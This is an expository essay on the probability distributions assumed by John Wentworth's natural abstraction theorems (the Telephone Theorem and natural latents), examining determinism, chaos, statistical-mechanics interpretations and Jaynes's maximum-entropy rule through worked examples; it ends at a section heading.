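# Where the probabilities come from in information-theoretic arguments for natural abstractions

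## What do the theorems about natural abstractions say, and what are their probabilities about?

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that a wide range of observers would arrive at because of how the world is. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. It replaces a lot of detail about molecules with one number, and it seems unlikely that only humans would think of it. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world is full of such summaries and that very different minds converge on them. Its main proponent is John Wentworth, an independent researcher who came to the subject from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. If an AI and its makers share concepts, the makers have a better chance of finding and reading those concepts inside the AI. The hypothesis concerns observers of any kind, though, and its mathematics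 comes from information theory and statistical physics.

*Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner, gives careful versions of several of Wentworth's results and separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, which experiments have to settle. The second is that these abstractions are functions of information that a system conserves or stores many times over. Theorems can help with the second claim, and the two main ones are the Telephone Theorem and a result about what Wentworth calls natural latents. Both are statements about a probability distribution, but it is much less clear what that distribution describes.

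### One gas in a box

The microstate of a gas in a sealed box is its complete physical state, which for a classical gas means the position and momentum of every molecule. Each position and each momentum takes three numbers, so the microstate of $n$ molecules takes $6n$ numbers. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules. Classical mechanics is deterministic, meaning that each microstate has exactly one future and one past.

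People measure macrovariables rather than microstates. A macrovariable is a quantity, such as energy or pressure, that takes the same value on many microstates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) gives the example of swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules in a gas, which changes the microstate but not the gas's macroscopic condition. The microstates that share given values of the chosen macrovariables make up a macrostate, and coarse-graining replaces each microstate with the macrostate it belongs to.

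A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of microstates. For a gas, physicists normally use the Liouville measure, which is ordinary volume in the $6n$-dimensional space of positions and momenta. They use it largely because the dynamics preserves it, so a set of microstates may stretch and fold over time, but its volume stays the same. A probability distribution $P$ is a measure of total size 1, so it gives every set of microstates a number between 0 and 1.

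Information theory starts from such a $P$. Divide the box into eight equal cells, pick one molecule, and let $X$ be the cell it is in. If $P$ gives each cell probability 1/8, the entropy of $X$, defined as

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x),$$

comes to 3 bits, which matches the three yes-or-no questions it would take to find the molecule. Now let $Y$ be the answer to the question "left half or right half?". Someone who learns $Y$ still has four cells to choose from, so the conditional entropy $H(X|Y)$ is 2 bits. The difference, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, is the mutual information, here 1 bit: the amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. (Positions and momenta are real numbers, and pinning one down exactly would take infinitely many bits. Assume a very fine grid wherever an entropy of microstates comes up.)

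The last ingredient is conditional independence. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the microstates of two chunks of the gas that are well apart, and suppose a fair coin toss determined whether the whole box was heated to 20°C or 80°C. The molecular speeds in the first chunk reveal the temperature, which affects the speeds in the second chunk, so $I(X_1;X_2)$ is about 1 bit. But if you already know the temperature $T$, observing the first chunk adds practically nothing to what you know about the second. The chunks are independent given the temperature, which means that $P(x_1,x_2|t) = P(x_1|t)\,P(x_2|t)$, or equivalently $I(X_1;X_2|T) = 0$.

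### A property of the gas, whoever is looking

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) makes the strongest version of the claim about gases. The molecules bounce around chaotically, and every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time the observer has lost all information about the gas except the conserved quantities, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. The best available predictions then come from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution (the textbook formula for the spread of molecular speeds in equilibrium) with those three values plugged in. This is true whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Wentworth writes that it is "a property of the physical gas" that a handful of parameters exhausts the useful information.

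Wentworth calls this approach "territory-first" because it looks for the source of an abstraction in the physical system. The "mind-first" alternative would be to train many neural networks on real-world data and look inside them for shared representations. Wentworth says the territory-first story mostly talks about the physical system and mostly does not talk about any particular mind. But the argument still needs a premise about the observer, who must start out with some uncertainty for chaos to amplify. Wentworth adds that even a superintelligence would have some uncertainty, which is plausible for any real box of gas, but this is still a claim about the observer rather than the gas.

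One example does not make a theory, and Wentworth has two theorems meant for physical systems in general.

### The Telephone Theorem

The name comes from the game in which people whisper a message down a line and it comes out unrecognisable at the end. The mathematical version is a Markov chain $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$, a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. For the gas, let $M_0$ be the state of a small region in the middle of the box, and let $M_1, M_2, \dots$ be the states of successive shells of gas around it, over some stretch of time. Molecules act on one another only at close range, so any information the outer shells carry about the middle must have come through the inner ones.

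No shell can carry more information about $M_0$ than the shell before it did. So $I(M_0;M_n)$ can only fall as $n$ grows, and since mutual information is never negative, it has a floor. A sequence that only falls and has a floor converges, which means that the drops between neighbouring shells shrink towards zero. Each drop has a useful form:

$$I(M_0;M_n) - I(M_0;M_{n+1}) = I(M_0;M_n|M_{n+1}).$$

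The right-hand side is what $M_n$ could still add about $M_0$ for someone who already had $M_{n+1}$. Suppose it is zero. Then $M_n$ adds nothing to $M_{n+1}$, and the chain guarantees that $M_{n+1}$ adds nothing to $M_n$ either, so both must lead to the same conclusions about $M_0$:

$$P(M_0|M_n) = P(M_0|M_{n+1}).$$

We can call the left side $f_n(M_n)$ and the right side $f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$. The two sides are equal, so you can compute the same quantity from either shell. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint, and according to the theorem, only constraints of this kind carry information over long distances. In the box that somebody heated on a coin toss, you get the same temperature from every shell, so information about it reaches distant shells, but information about the position of a particular molecule in the middle does not.

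Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives a precise statement of the central step. The variables $M_0, M_1, \dots$ are functions on one finite sample space with a given probability distribution $P$, and they form a Markov chain. Then for any $n \geq 1$, $I(M_n;M_0) = I(M_{n+1};M_0)$ if and only if there are functions $f_n$ and $f_{n+1}$ such that $f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$ with probability 1 and $f_n(M_n)$ predicts $M_0$ as well as $M_n$ does (and likewise for $n+1$). The proof takes $f_n(m_n)$ to be the conditional distribution $P(M_0|M_n = m_n)$, as above.

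Lang's theorem concerns a single link at which the chain loses no information. Chan, Lang and Jenner prove a limit version that also covers continuous variables with densities. In that version, $f_n(M_n)$ converges in probability to a random variable, meaning that the chance that the two differ by more than any fixed amount goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The theorem proves less than the slogan suggests. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix by the same three authors, points out that $f_n$ is just a conditional distribution, and that nothing in the theorem makes it small, simple or easy to interpret. The theorem also holds for a chain in which every shell copies everything about the middle of the box. Wentworth has sometimes cited it as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, but the three critics are right that it gives no such reason. Three numbers are enough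 for a gas because of the physics of gases, not because of the theorem.

The constraints also never have to hold exactly. In an example from Wentworth, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, with a little random error in each, throws the old one away, and repeats this with every new piece. The average lengths of successive generations are never exactly equal, but they get closer and closer, and a good deal of information about the first string survives forever. Chan, Lang and Jenner also suspect that the interesting abstractions are found at some finite distance, whereas the theorem applies at infinity.

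### Natural latents

The second result, from Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), deals much better with finite systems and approximation. A latent is a variable that a model adds to explain how observed variables are related. Psychologists' "general intelligence" is a familiar example, but the notion is much broader. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* explains that even a particular ball is a latent, because a person receives a mass of visual and tactile data from which the brain constructs the ball.

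Wentworth and Lorell impose two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$ over parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ of a system. Mediation is the condition that the parts are independent given the latent. Its error $\epsilon_{med}$ is a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{KL}\big(P[X_1,X_2,\Lambda]\;\big\|\;P[\Lambda]\,P[X_1|\Lambda]\,P[X_2|\Lambda]\big),$$

which is the average number of bits one would waste by describing the system as if the parts really were independent given $\Lambda$. With two parts this is the same number as $I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)$. Redundancy is the condition that each part alone is enough to recover the latent, and its error $\epsilon_{red}$ is a bound on $H(\Lambda|X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda|X_2)$. A latent that meets both conditions, exactly or approximately, is a natural latent.

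The temperature of the gas qualifies because either chunk gives a very precise estimate of it, and the chunks are nearly independent for someone who knows the temperature.

The core theorem links any mediator to any redundant variable, even if the two are different variables. If $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each of $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines $\Lambda'$, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post by the same pair, pictures $\Lambda$ as a pipe between the two parts, so information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe. The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given any value of $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are also equal, and a variable that is independent of itself must be constant. So each value of $\Lambda$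 goes with exactly one value of $\Lambda'$.

For the approximate case Wentworth and Lorell use a calculus of diagrams, but ordinary information theory gets to the same bound in two steps. First,

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) = I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'|\Lambda,X_1),$$

and redundancy makes the last term at most $\epsilon_{red}$. Then

$$I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) \;\leq\; I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) + I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda,X_2) \;\leq\; \epsilon_{med} + \epsilon_{red},$$

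where the final $\epsilon_{red}$ appears because someone who has $X_2$ is already nearly certain of $\Lambda'$, so $X_1$ has little left to add. Altogether $H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \leq \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$.

In the box example, let $\Lambda'$ be the answer to "is it above 50°C?", which either chunk can supply. Temperature and pressure together mediate between the chunks, and they determine the answer. So does any other mediator, even one that includes an unrelated die roll or the entire microstate of one chunk (which mediates trivially). In general, every mediator determines every redundant variable, so a mediator can contain extra information and a redundant variable can leave some out. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, which makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine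 each other.

If two agents make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables, then an agent whose latent is natural is guaranteed that it is a function of the other agent's latent, whatever that latent is. Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents carry this guarantee. The other agent could use $X_1$ itself as its latent, or $X_2$ itself, so a latent with this guarantee must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires it to be recoverable from each variable alone.

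Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only when the two parts are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them, which is a strong condition. Two single flips of a coin of unknown bias don't have even a good approximate natural latent, because one flip is far too little data to recover the bias. The conditions can also fail for a variable that looks almost identical to one that satisfies them. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of many rolls of a biased die. The bias, to the precision that the rolls allow, is a natural latent, but the exact average frequencies in those rolls are not, because anyone who knows the frequencies and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll. The exact total energy of a gas would fail for the same reason.

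That earlier post also used a weaker form of redundancy, in which each part alone gives as much information about the latent as both parts together but need not determine its value. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* states that if a latent of this weaker, "stochastic" kind exists, so does one of the stronger kind. The first proof had a gap. In August 2026 Lorell produced a computer-checked proof that holds for every distribution over two finite observables, with errors that grow by at most a constant factor.

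### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias $\Lambda$, and she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the flips, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The batches are $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is the median of the first batch.

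Given the bias, the flips are independent, so $\epsilon_{med} = 0$. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch determines it only approximately, because with a nearly fair coin the two batches may well disagree, and the size of this error is the average entropy of the first median given the second batch. There are only $1001^2$ possible pairs of head counts, so a short program can add up all the terms, and the answer is 0.058 bits. The theorem then puts the entropy of the median given the bias at no more than $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. (Twice 0.058 is generous. Only one of the two redundancy conditions has any error here, so the derivation above gives 0.058 directly. Wentworth and Lorell leave a version of this as an exercise.)

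A rough calculation shows where the number comes from. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$, so the median is substantially uncertain only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. In that case, the uncertainty is at most 1 bit. Under Carol's uniform prior, the bias has about a 0.06 chance of lying in that range, which gives roughly 0.06 bits.

The 0.06 error depends on Carol's prior. Had she been sure from the start that the bias lay between 0.49 and 0.51, she would have learned almost nothing about the first median from the second batch, and the error would have been close to a full bit. The median would then no longer have counted as redundant, even if the coin and the results of all two thousand flips had been the same.

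### The distribution that the theorems take as given

The theorems depend on $P$ throughout, as the coin example does. Entropy, mutual information and Kullback–Leibler divergence are all sums weighted by $P$, and "independent given the temperature", "with probability 1" and "Markov chain" are all conditions on $P$. In the Telephone Theorem, the quantity preserved along the chain, $f_n(M_n)$, is itself a conditional probability distribution, so the abstraction consists of probabilities derived from $P$ as well as being measured with it.

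Lang's statement explicitly begins with a given $P$, and Wentworth and Lorell note in an appendix that they assume the joint distribution from the outset. In Daniel Filan's interview for the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth agreed that the formulation was "all about probabilistic conditional independence", and volunteered that it copes badly with purely mathematical abstractions such as the concept of a group. The mathematics is sound without an account of where $P$ comes from. But the claim about the gas is about the physical world, and to reach it from the theorems one has to say what $P$ corresponds to in the world or in somebody's head.

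Wentworth and Lorell's writings differ on what $P$ represents. Their 2025 paper opens with two Bayesian agents, who hold degrees of belief and revise them by the rules of probability, and $P$ is the set of predictions on which the two have converged. Its discussion of the gas also starts from uncertainty about the temperature before anyone has looked. In the appendix to *Natural Latents: The Math*, however, $P$ over the observables consists of fixed "true frequencies" in the world, which different agents model in different ways. They call this a toy picture and a convenient starting point, probably not the most general one. The theorems hold under either interpretation, but it isn't obvious that a property of the agents' predictions is also a property of the gas.

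Philosophers of physics have argued about the same question in statistical mechanics for well over a century, and their answers come in three basic kinds. On the ignorance reading, $P$ is the degree of belief of an agent who lacks information, such as one who knows the energy and volume of the gas but nothing about individual molecules. Myrvold (2014) observes in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics* that textbooks tend to introduce the subject this way.

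On the objective-chance reading, $P$ is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone knows or believes. Myrvold worries that the deterministic laws of classical physics seem to leave no room for such chances.

On the typicality reading, $P$ only makes the word "most" precise. A behaviour is typical if it occurs for all initial conditions except a set of very small measure. According to *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024), a statement like $P(A) = 1/3$ then has no significance. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (2001), accordingly calls typicality a "less detailed concept" than probability.

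## Why is a deterministic world a problem for these theorems?

If classical mechanics fully describes the gas in the box, the gas has a single history, because classical mechanics is deterministic. A claim about the physical gas ought then to be a claim about that history. But the theorems need a probability distribution, and the most literal way to make one from a single history is to assign that history probability 1 and every other history probability 0.

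### A distribution with one point

A distribution that gives a single history probability 1 has zero entropy, because the entropy formula has only one term and $\log_2 1 = 0$. Every quantity that the history fixes therefore has zero entropy too. The mutual information between any two of these quantities is also zero, since it can't exceed the entropy of either one.

In the earlier example, somebody heated a box of gas to 20°C or 80°C on a coin toss. While both outcomes had probability 1/2, two distant chunks of the gas had about 1 bit of mutual information. If the coin came up 80°C and we assign probability 1 to what happened, they have 0 bits, even though both are still at 80°C. Mutual information measures how two things vary together across possibilities, and only one possibility remains.

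Every variable in this setting is a constant, so every variable satisfies the two conditions that Wentworth and Lorell place on natural latents. Mediation holds because constants are independent given anything, and redundancy holds because $H(\Lambda)$ is zero even before conditioning on any part. The temperature is therefore an exact natural latent, but so are the position of one particular molecule to the nearest nanometre and the number of molecules whose speed in metres per second rounds to a prime. The result that any two natural latents determine each other is still true, but only because constants trivially determine one another.

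The Telephone Theorem also becomes trivial, because $I(M_0;M_n)$ is zero from the first shell onwards. The theorems all still hold for a one-point distribution, but we can no longer use them to distinguish the temperature from irrelevant variables.

### With the full microstate, nothing gets lost

So $P$ has to put some weight on histories that never happen. Suppose that we have a suitable distribution over initial microstates, wherever it came from. Let $M_0$ be the microstate of the whole box at the start and $M_n$ its microstate $n$ steps later, again on a very fine grid. Reversible deterministic dynamics sends different states to different states. Anyone who has $M_n$ can therefore work out $M_0$, which means that $H(M_0|M_n) = 0$ and

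$$I(M_0;M_n) = H(M_0) - H(M_0|M_n) = H(M_0) \quad \text{for every } n.$$

In a deterministic, reversible system, the information never drops. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, describes each step of such a system as a fixed permutation of its states. A permutation only changes which state has which probability, so the entropy stays the same. For real-valued positions and momenta, entropy is defined with an integral instead of a sum, and it also stays constant because the dynamics preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta (Liouville's theorem).

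This is awkward, because Wentworth applies the Telephone Theorem to successive snapshots of a box of gas as well as to shells in space, and concludes that only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume survive. With full classical microstates, everything survives. Take the initial position of some molecule in the middle of the box. For each $n$ there is a function $f_n$ that recovers this position from the microstate $n$ steps later, by running the dynamics backwards. That makes it a deterministic constraint in exactly the theorem's sense. The function $f_n$ is hideous and gets worse as $n$ grows, whereas the energy is the same short formula every time, but the theorem has no requirement that $f_n$ be short. (Wentworth's own version of the example relies on quantum uncertainty that chaos amplifies, which takes it outside classical physics.)

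You lose information only if you look at less than the whole state. Ebtekar lists three ways this can happen. An instrument may have limited numerical precision, so it misses small differences until chaos makes them large. It may cover only part of the system, in which case interactions can raise the entropy of each part while the entropy of the whole stays constant. Or the observer may lack the computing power to run the dynamics backwards. A pressure gauge is an example of limited precision, while each of Wentworth's shells covers only part of the system.

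### Partial views need not form a Markov chain

The Telephone Theorem also needs its variables to form a Markov chain. Full microstates do so automatically, but partial views of them often don't.

Suppose a dial has four quadrants, numbered 0 to 3 in order, and a hand that moves forward one quadrant at every tick. All four starting positions are equally likely, and you can see only whether the hand is in the right half (quadrants 0 and 1) or the left half (quadrants 2 and 3). The starting reading carries no information about the reading one tick later, because a hand that starts in either half is equally likely to stay there or cross over. But after two ticks the hand is always in the opposite half. The mutual information between the starting reading and the current one is therefore 1 bit at the start, 0 after one tick, and 1 bit again after two.

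That can't happen in a Markov chain. It happens here because the previous reading adds information that the current one lacks. If the hand is on the right and was also there a tick ago, it is about to leave. A gas won't do this on any timescale that matters. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives Poincaré's general theorem that almost every microstate of an isolated system eventually returns arbitrarily close to where it started, but the wait is typically astronomically long.

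A Markov chain is lumpable if its coarse-grained version is also Markov. *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that most coarse-grainings break the Markov property, and distinguishes two kinds of lumpability. A chain is strongly lumpable if the coarse version is Markov, with the same transition probabilities, for every initial distribution, and weakly lumpable if the coarse version is Markov for at least one. The test for strong lumpability, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates from an older textbook, is whether all microstates in a macrostate have the same probability of moving to each macrostate.

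A deterministic system passes this test only if its macroscopic dynamics is also deterministic. Each microstate moves to a given macrostate with probability 0 or 1, so if that probability is the same for every microstate in a macrostate, the macrostate also moves there with probability 0 or 1. So if the macroscopic behaviour of a deterministic system looks like a Markov chain with some transition probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, it does so only for some initial distributions.

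It does work in many systems. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) describes "multibaker maps", whose states have a visible part and a supply of hidden digits. At every step, a deterministic, reversible rule determines where the visible part goes based on the hidden digits. The visible part follows a Markov chain if you average over the hidden digits, treating them as uniform and independent, but it would follow a fixed path if they were all zero.

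Werndl (2009) gives the most general result of this sort in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*. Suppose a system's dynamics preserves some probability measure and never carries a region with probability strictly between 0 and 1 exactly back onto itself, after any number of steps. Then the readings of any instrument with finitely many possible readings (and more than one), however fine, will look random, in the sense that some reading has at least two possible successors, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This partly explains why a deterministic world can look so random. But Werndl's definition of a deterministic system already includes a probability measure on its states. Werndl adopts the common assumption that such a measure can represent probability, and sets the justification aside as a deep issue for statistical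 mechanics. The instrument only converts these existing probabilities over microstates into probabilities over readings.

### Where the noise comes from

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pictures the world as a big causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The shells of gas are layers that separate the inside of the graph from the outside. In the usual probabilistic version, each variable depends on its direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another.

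In a deterministic world, anything that acts as noise was already present in the initial conditions. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, treats probabilities this way in *Causality*. The opening chapter, *Introduction to probabilities, graphs, and causal models*, says that the book's later deterministic treatment uses probabilities only to express uncertainty about unobserved facts. On this view, "the noise terms are independent" is a claim about how probability is spread over initial conditions, and the causal arrows alone can't establish it.

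In the shells of gas, local forces between molecules don't guarantee that all the information the outer shells carry about the middle came through the inner ones. Suppose the molecules in the outermost shell always start in a scaled-up copy of the arrangement in the middle. The outermost shell then carries information about the middle that the shells in between lack, so the Markov assumption fails even though the forces are local. The assumption needs both local forces and initial conditions without correlations of this kind.

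Wentworth's example of copying lengths of string depends on the same assumption. Suppose each cut has a standard error of 1 mm. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel in the average of each generation, because the number of pieces doubles every time, and the total error in the average levels off at 1 mm. If instead all the cuts in a generation share the same random error, independent of the errors in other generations, the errors don't cancel within a generation. After a hundred generations the average is off by about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ mm, and the error keeps growing without limit. Whether the length of the first string lasts forever as an abstraction or slowly disappears therefore depends on the distribution over the errors.

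Ebtekar proves that causal graphs with independent noise can emerge from deterministic laws, provided that the initial condition is suitably random. The proof uses a family of cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a local rule, whose fine-grained dynamics can be deterministic and reversible. Their coarse-grained behaviour has constant transition probabilities and fits a causal graph in Pearl's sense, with all the arrows pointing towards the future. Each cell starts with an endless sequence of random digits, and Ebtekar compares the dynamics to a conveyor belt that delivers a fresh digit at every step. Ebtekar acknowledges that the observable universe had only one initial state, and suggests thinking of the random initial condition as standing for a typical draw from the distribution.

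One could also doubt that it matters whether the randomness is in the initial conditions or in the outcomes. Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, argues that a deterministic model with random initial conditions and a model with random outcomes can match on everything anyone has observed, and that we should be realists only about what they have in common. Both have a set of possible histories with weights attached. If Nolland is right, determinism itself is much less of a worry, but both models still contain the weights, and Nolland says that whether to read them as chances, degrees of belief or something else needs further argument.

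### Chaos and the missing digits

Wentworth's reply to all this is that chaos puts physics on "easy mode". The standard illustration is a frictionless billiard table. Suppose that a ball sets off with a tiny angular error $\Delta\theta$ and rolls a distance $L$ before it hits the next ball. It arrives off target by about $L\,\Delta\theta$, and if the balls have radius $R$, the second ball leaves with an angular error of about

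$$\frac{L}{2R}\,\Delta\theta.$$

A pool ball is about 5.7 cm across, so if the balls roll 57 cm between collisions, each collision multiplies the error by ten. After nine collisions, an initial error of a billionth of a radian is so large that you can't predict where the next ball will go. On AXRP, Wentworth assumed that the error roughly doubles at each collision, in which case it would take thirty. The exception is the total energy, which elastic collisions conserve, so an observer who knew it to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% at the end.

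Determinism affects the claim that energy persists differently from the claim that everything else is lost. The first is true of every microstate, so it holds under any distribution, while the second is a claim about $P$.

In a toy example, the state is a string of bits that is endless in both directions, and the whole string moves one place to the left at each step. A sensor reads ten consecutive bits, starting with positions 1 to 10 at step 0. An observer knows only the bits in positions 1 to 15. The dynamics are deterministic, and they are also reversible because you can always shift the string back.

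At step $t$ the sensor reads the bits that started in positions $t+1$ to $t+10$. Up to step 5, these are all among the 15 known bits, so the observer predicts the reading perfectly. The reading includes its first unknown bit at step 6, only one known bit at step 14, and no known bits from step 15 on. The table shows how many bits of information the 15 known bits carry about the reading, under two assumptions about the string.

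| Step | Original positions in view | All bits fair and independent | String repeats every 15 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6–15 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 7–16 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 11–20 | 5 | 10 |
| 14 | 15–24 | 1 | 10 |
| 15 | 16–25 | 0 | 10 |

The column for fair and independent bits shows Wentworth's story in a simple case. The string still contains the known bits, but they have moved to the left of the sensor and no longer help predict what it reads. Knowing more bits only delays this. An observer who knew the first million would be in the same position after a million steps. This is the most persuasive part of the argument from chaos, because observers with very different amounts of knowledge all end up equally unable to predict the sensor's readings, unless they know everything.

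But if the string repeats every 15 bits, no information is lost. The bit in position 16 is the same as the bit in position 1, so an observer who knows about the repetition can predict every future reading.

A distribution in between gives a different answer. Suppose the bits come from flipping a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Then the first 15 bits are evidence about the bias, and the bias affects every later bit. From step 15 onwards, the known bits carry about 0.91 bits of information about each reading, and that number never falls. A theory of natural abstractions should pick out the bias, because it is a single summary that remains relevant arbitrarily far away. Although the dynamics are the same in all three cases, there is no such summary with fair and independent bits, and with the repeating string the summary is the whole 15-bit pattern.

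You get the same shift if you start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly double it, dropping the whole-number part each time, because doubling moves the binary digits one place to the left. The only difference is that the endless string keeps the digits that are dropped here. Nolland points out that if you record only which half of the interval the number is in at each step, you get exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses, as long as the starting number is uniformly distributed. The fairness of the bits corresponds to the uniform measure on the interval, which someone has to choose.

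The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) takes a similarly deflationary view. It holds that chaotic behaviour is always deterministic and that the apparent randomness from coarse-graining is "only an epistemic form of nondeterminism". Even the usual definition of chaos needs a measure, because it requires nearby trajectories to separate exponentially for almost all starting points, meaning all except a set of measure zero. A weaker definition needs no measure, but it only guarantees that some neighbour of each point eventually moves away from it, and those neighbours could themselves form a set of measure zero. Wentworth needs the stronger definition, because otherwise the observer's uncertainty might hardly grow at all.

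### Why would anyone be uncertain?

Wentworth openly assumed that the observer starts with some uncertainty, and Filan spent a good part of the interview asking what justified this assumption. Filan believes that physics is deterministic, and couldn't see why anything inside a deterministic universe should be uncertain about anything else.

Wentworth first answered that instruments have limited precision. A ruler's lines are only so close together, and nobody can tell by eye where a ball is to the nanometre. Filan restated this as a many-to-one function, in which many states of the billiard balls produce the same state of the observer. But he objected that deterministic physics, at least the kind he believes in, never sends two states to one. Wentworth replied that the many-to-one function goes from the system's state to the observations, not to the system's future state. He is right, so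 reversible dynamics don't contradict the observer's ignorance. However, a ruler only groups positions that look alike. It doesn't assign probabilities to the positions within a group, and chaos would have to act on those probabilities.

Filan then pointed out that he is a physical system too. If chaos makes everything sensitive to everything else, he asked, why do the balls in effect measure their own initial state very well while he does not? Wentworth agreed that a world in which Filan happened to start out with a perfect measurement would be coherent, but said that this is not what we observe. One could test this by having Filan guess where the balls are, having someone else measure them to the nanometre, and calculating the mutual information from the accuracy of the guesses. This would be a good way to show that people know little about billiard balls, but estimating mutual information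 takes many guesses, and the estimate would depend on Filan as much as on the balls.

He also replied that a state can be sensitive to many things without carrying information about all of them. In a simple chaotic system, the first 10 bits of the state at one step depend on the first 11 bits a step earlier, on the first 12 bits a step before that, and so on. After enough steps, those 10 bits depend on a hundred earlier bits. Each earlier bit has an effect, but the effects are combined in only 10 bits, which can't record all hundred.

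Filan still objected that, given the initial conditions, each physical system could have been only one way. Wentworth replied with an argument about size. A human body contains thousands of moles of molecules, and the rest of the universe contains vastly more. Unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure, the body can't encode both its own state and the state of everything else. This is the best argument in the exchange, because it applies to any observer who is part of the world, however intelligent. For example, an agent with 10 bits of memory in an environment of 100 bits has $2^{10}$ memory states for $2^{100}$ environment states, so each memory state has to cover $2^{90}$ environment states on average.

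The argument establishes only that there is a very large set of possibilities the agent can't tell apart. It gives no way to weight them, and the string example shows that what gets lost depends on the weights. It also treats all $2^{100}$ states as possible, although on Filan's view only one of them was ever possible.

There is also the exception for simple structure. Filan asked whether thermodynamics tells us that the universe began in a state of low entropy. "Not that I know of", Wentworth said. Physicists commonly assume that it did, and Chakraborty describes this assumption under its usual name, the Past Hypothesis. Filan then asked whether such a state would be easy to encode, but moved on before Wentworth answered. Encoding it may be harder than it sounds, because a macrostate can have a short description even if singling out one microstate within it takes an enormous number of bits.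 For an ordinary macroscopic system, Ebtekar estimates around a thousand bits for the macrostate and more than $10^{23}$ further bits for the microstate.

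## If the probabilities express ignorance, do abstractions depend on the observer?

The argument from size leaves every observer with a vast set of microstates and no way to weight them. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* for deriving the weights from the observer's ignorance. Of all the distributions that fit what they know, observers should choose the one with the highest entropy, because with any other they would be claiming information they don't have. Someone who knows only the list of possible states should give them all the same probability, and on learning more should keep the probabilities as close to equal as the facts allow.

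If $P$ expresses ignorance, it describes an observer's state of knowledge. Abstractions derived from $P$ may then belong to that observer rather than to the gas.

### From an average energy to a distribution

Suppose microstate $i$ has energy $E_i$, and all you know about the gas is that its average energy is $U$. You want the probabilities $p_i$ that make $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ as large as possible, subject to two conditions: they add up to 1, and they give the right average. (Natural logarithms only change the units.) The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition and maximises

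$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i \;-\; \alpha\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big) \;-\; \beta\Big(\sum_i p_iE_i - U\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $-\ln p_i - 1 - \alpha - \beta E_i = 0$, and therefore

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta E_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{-\beta E_j}.$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ is chosen so that the average energy is $U$. Physicists call this the canonical distribution and identify $\beta$ with $1/kT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If the molecules barely interact, the energy is a sum of one term per molecule, so the exponential splits into one factor per molecule. Each factor gives the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution that Wentworth says any observer of a gas will end up with.

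For example, if a system has three states with energies 0, 1 and 2 and an average energy of 0.5, the rule gives probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, each 0.434 times the one before. The probabilities 0.75, 0 and 0.25 give the same average energy, but using them means assuming that the middle state never occurs, and nothing you know supports that.

Jaynes held that such probabilities are the best estimates anyone could make from the given information, whether or not experiments agree with them. If experiments disagree, some relevant fact is missing from the constraints.

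### Summaries that stay the same size

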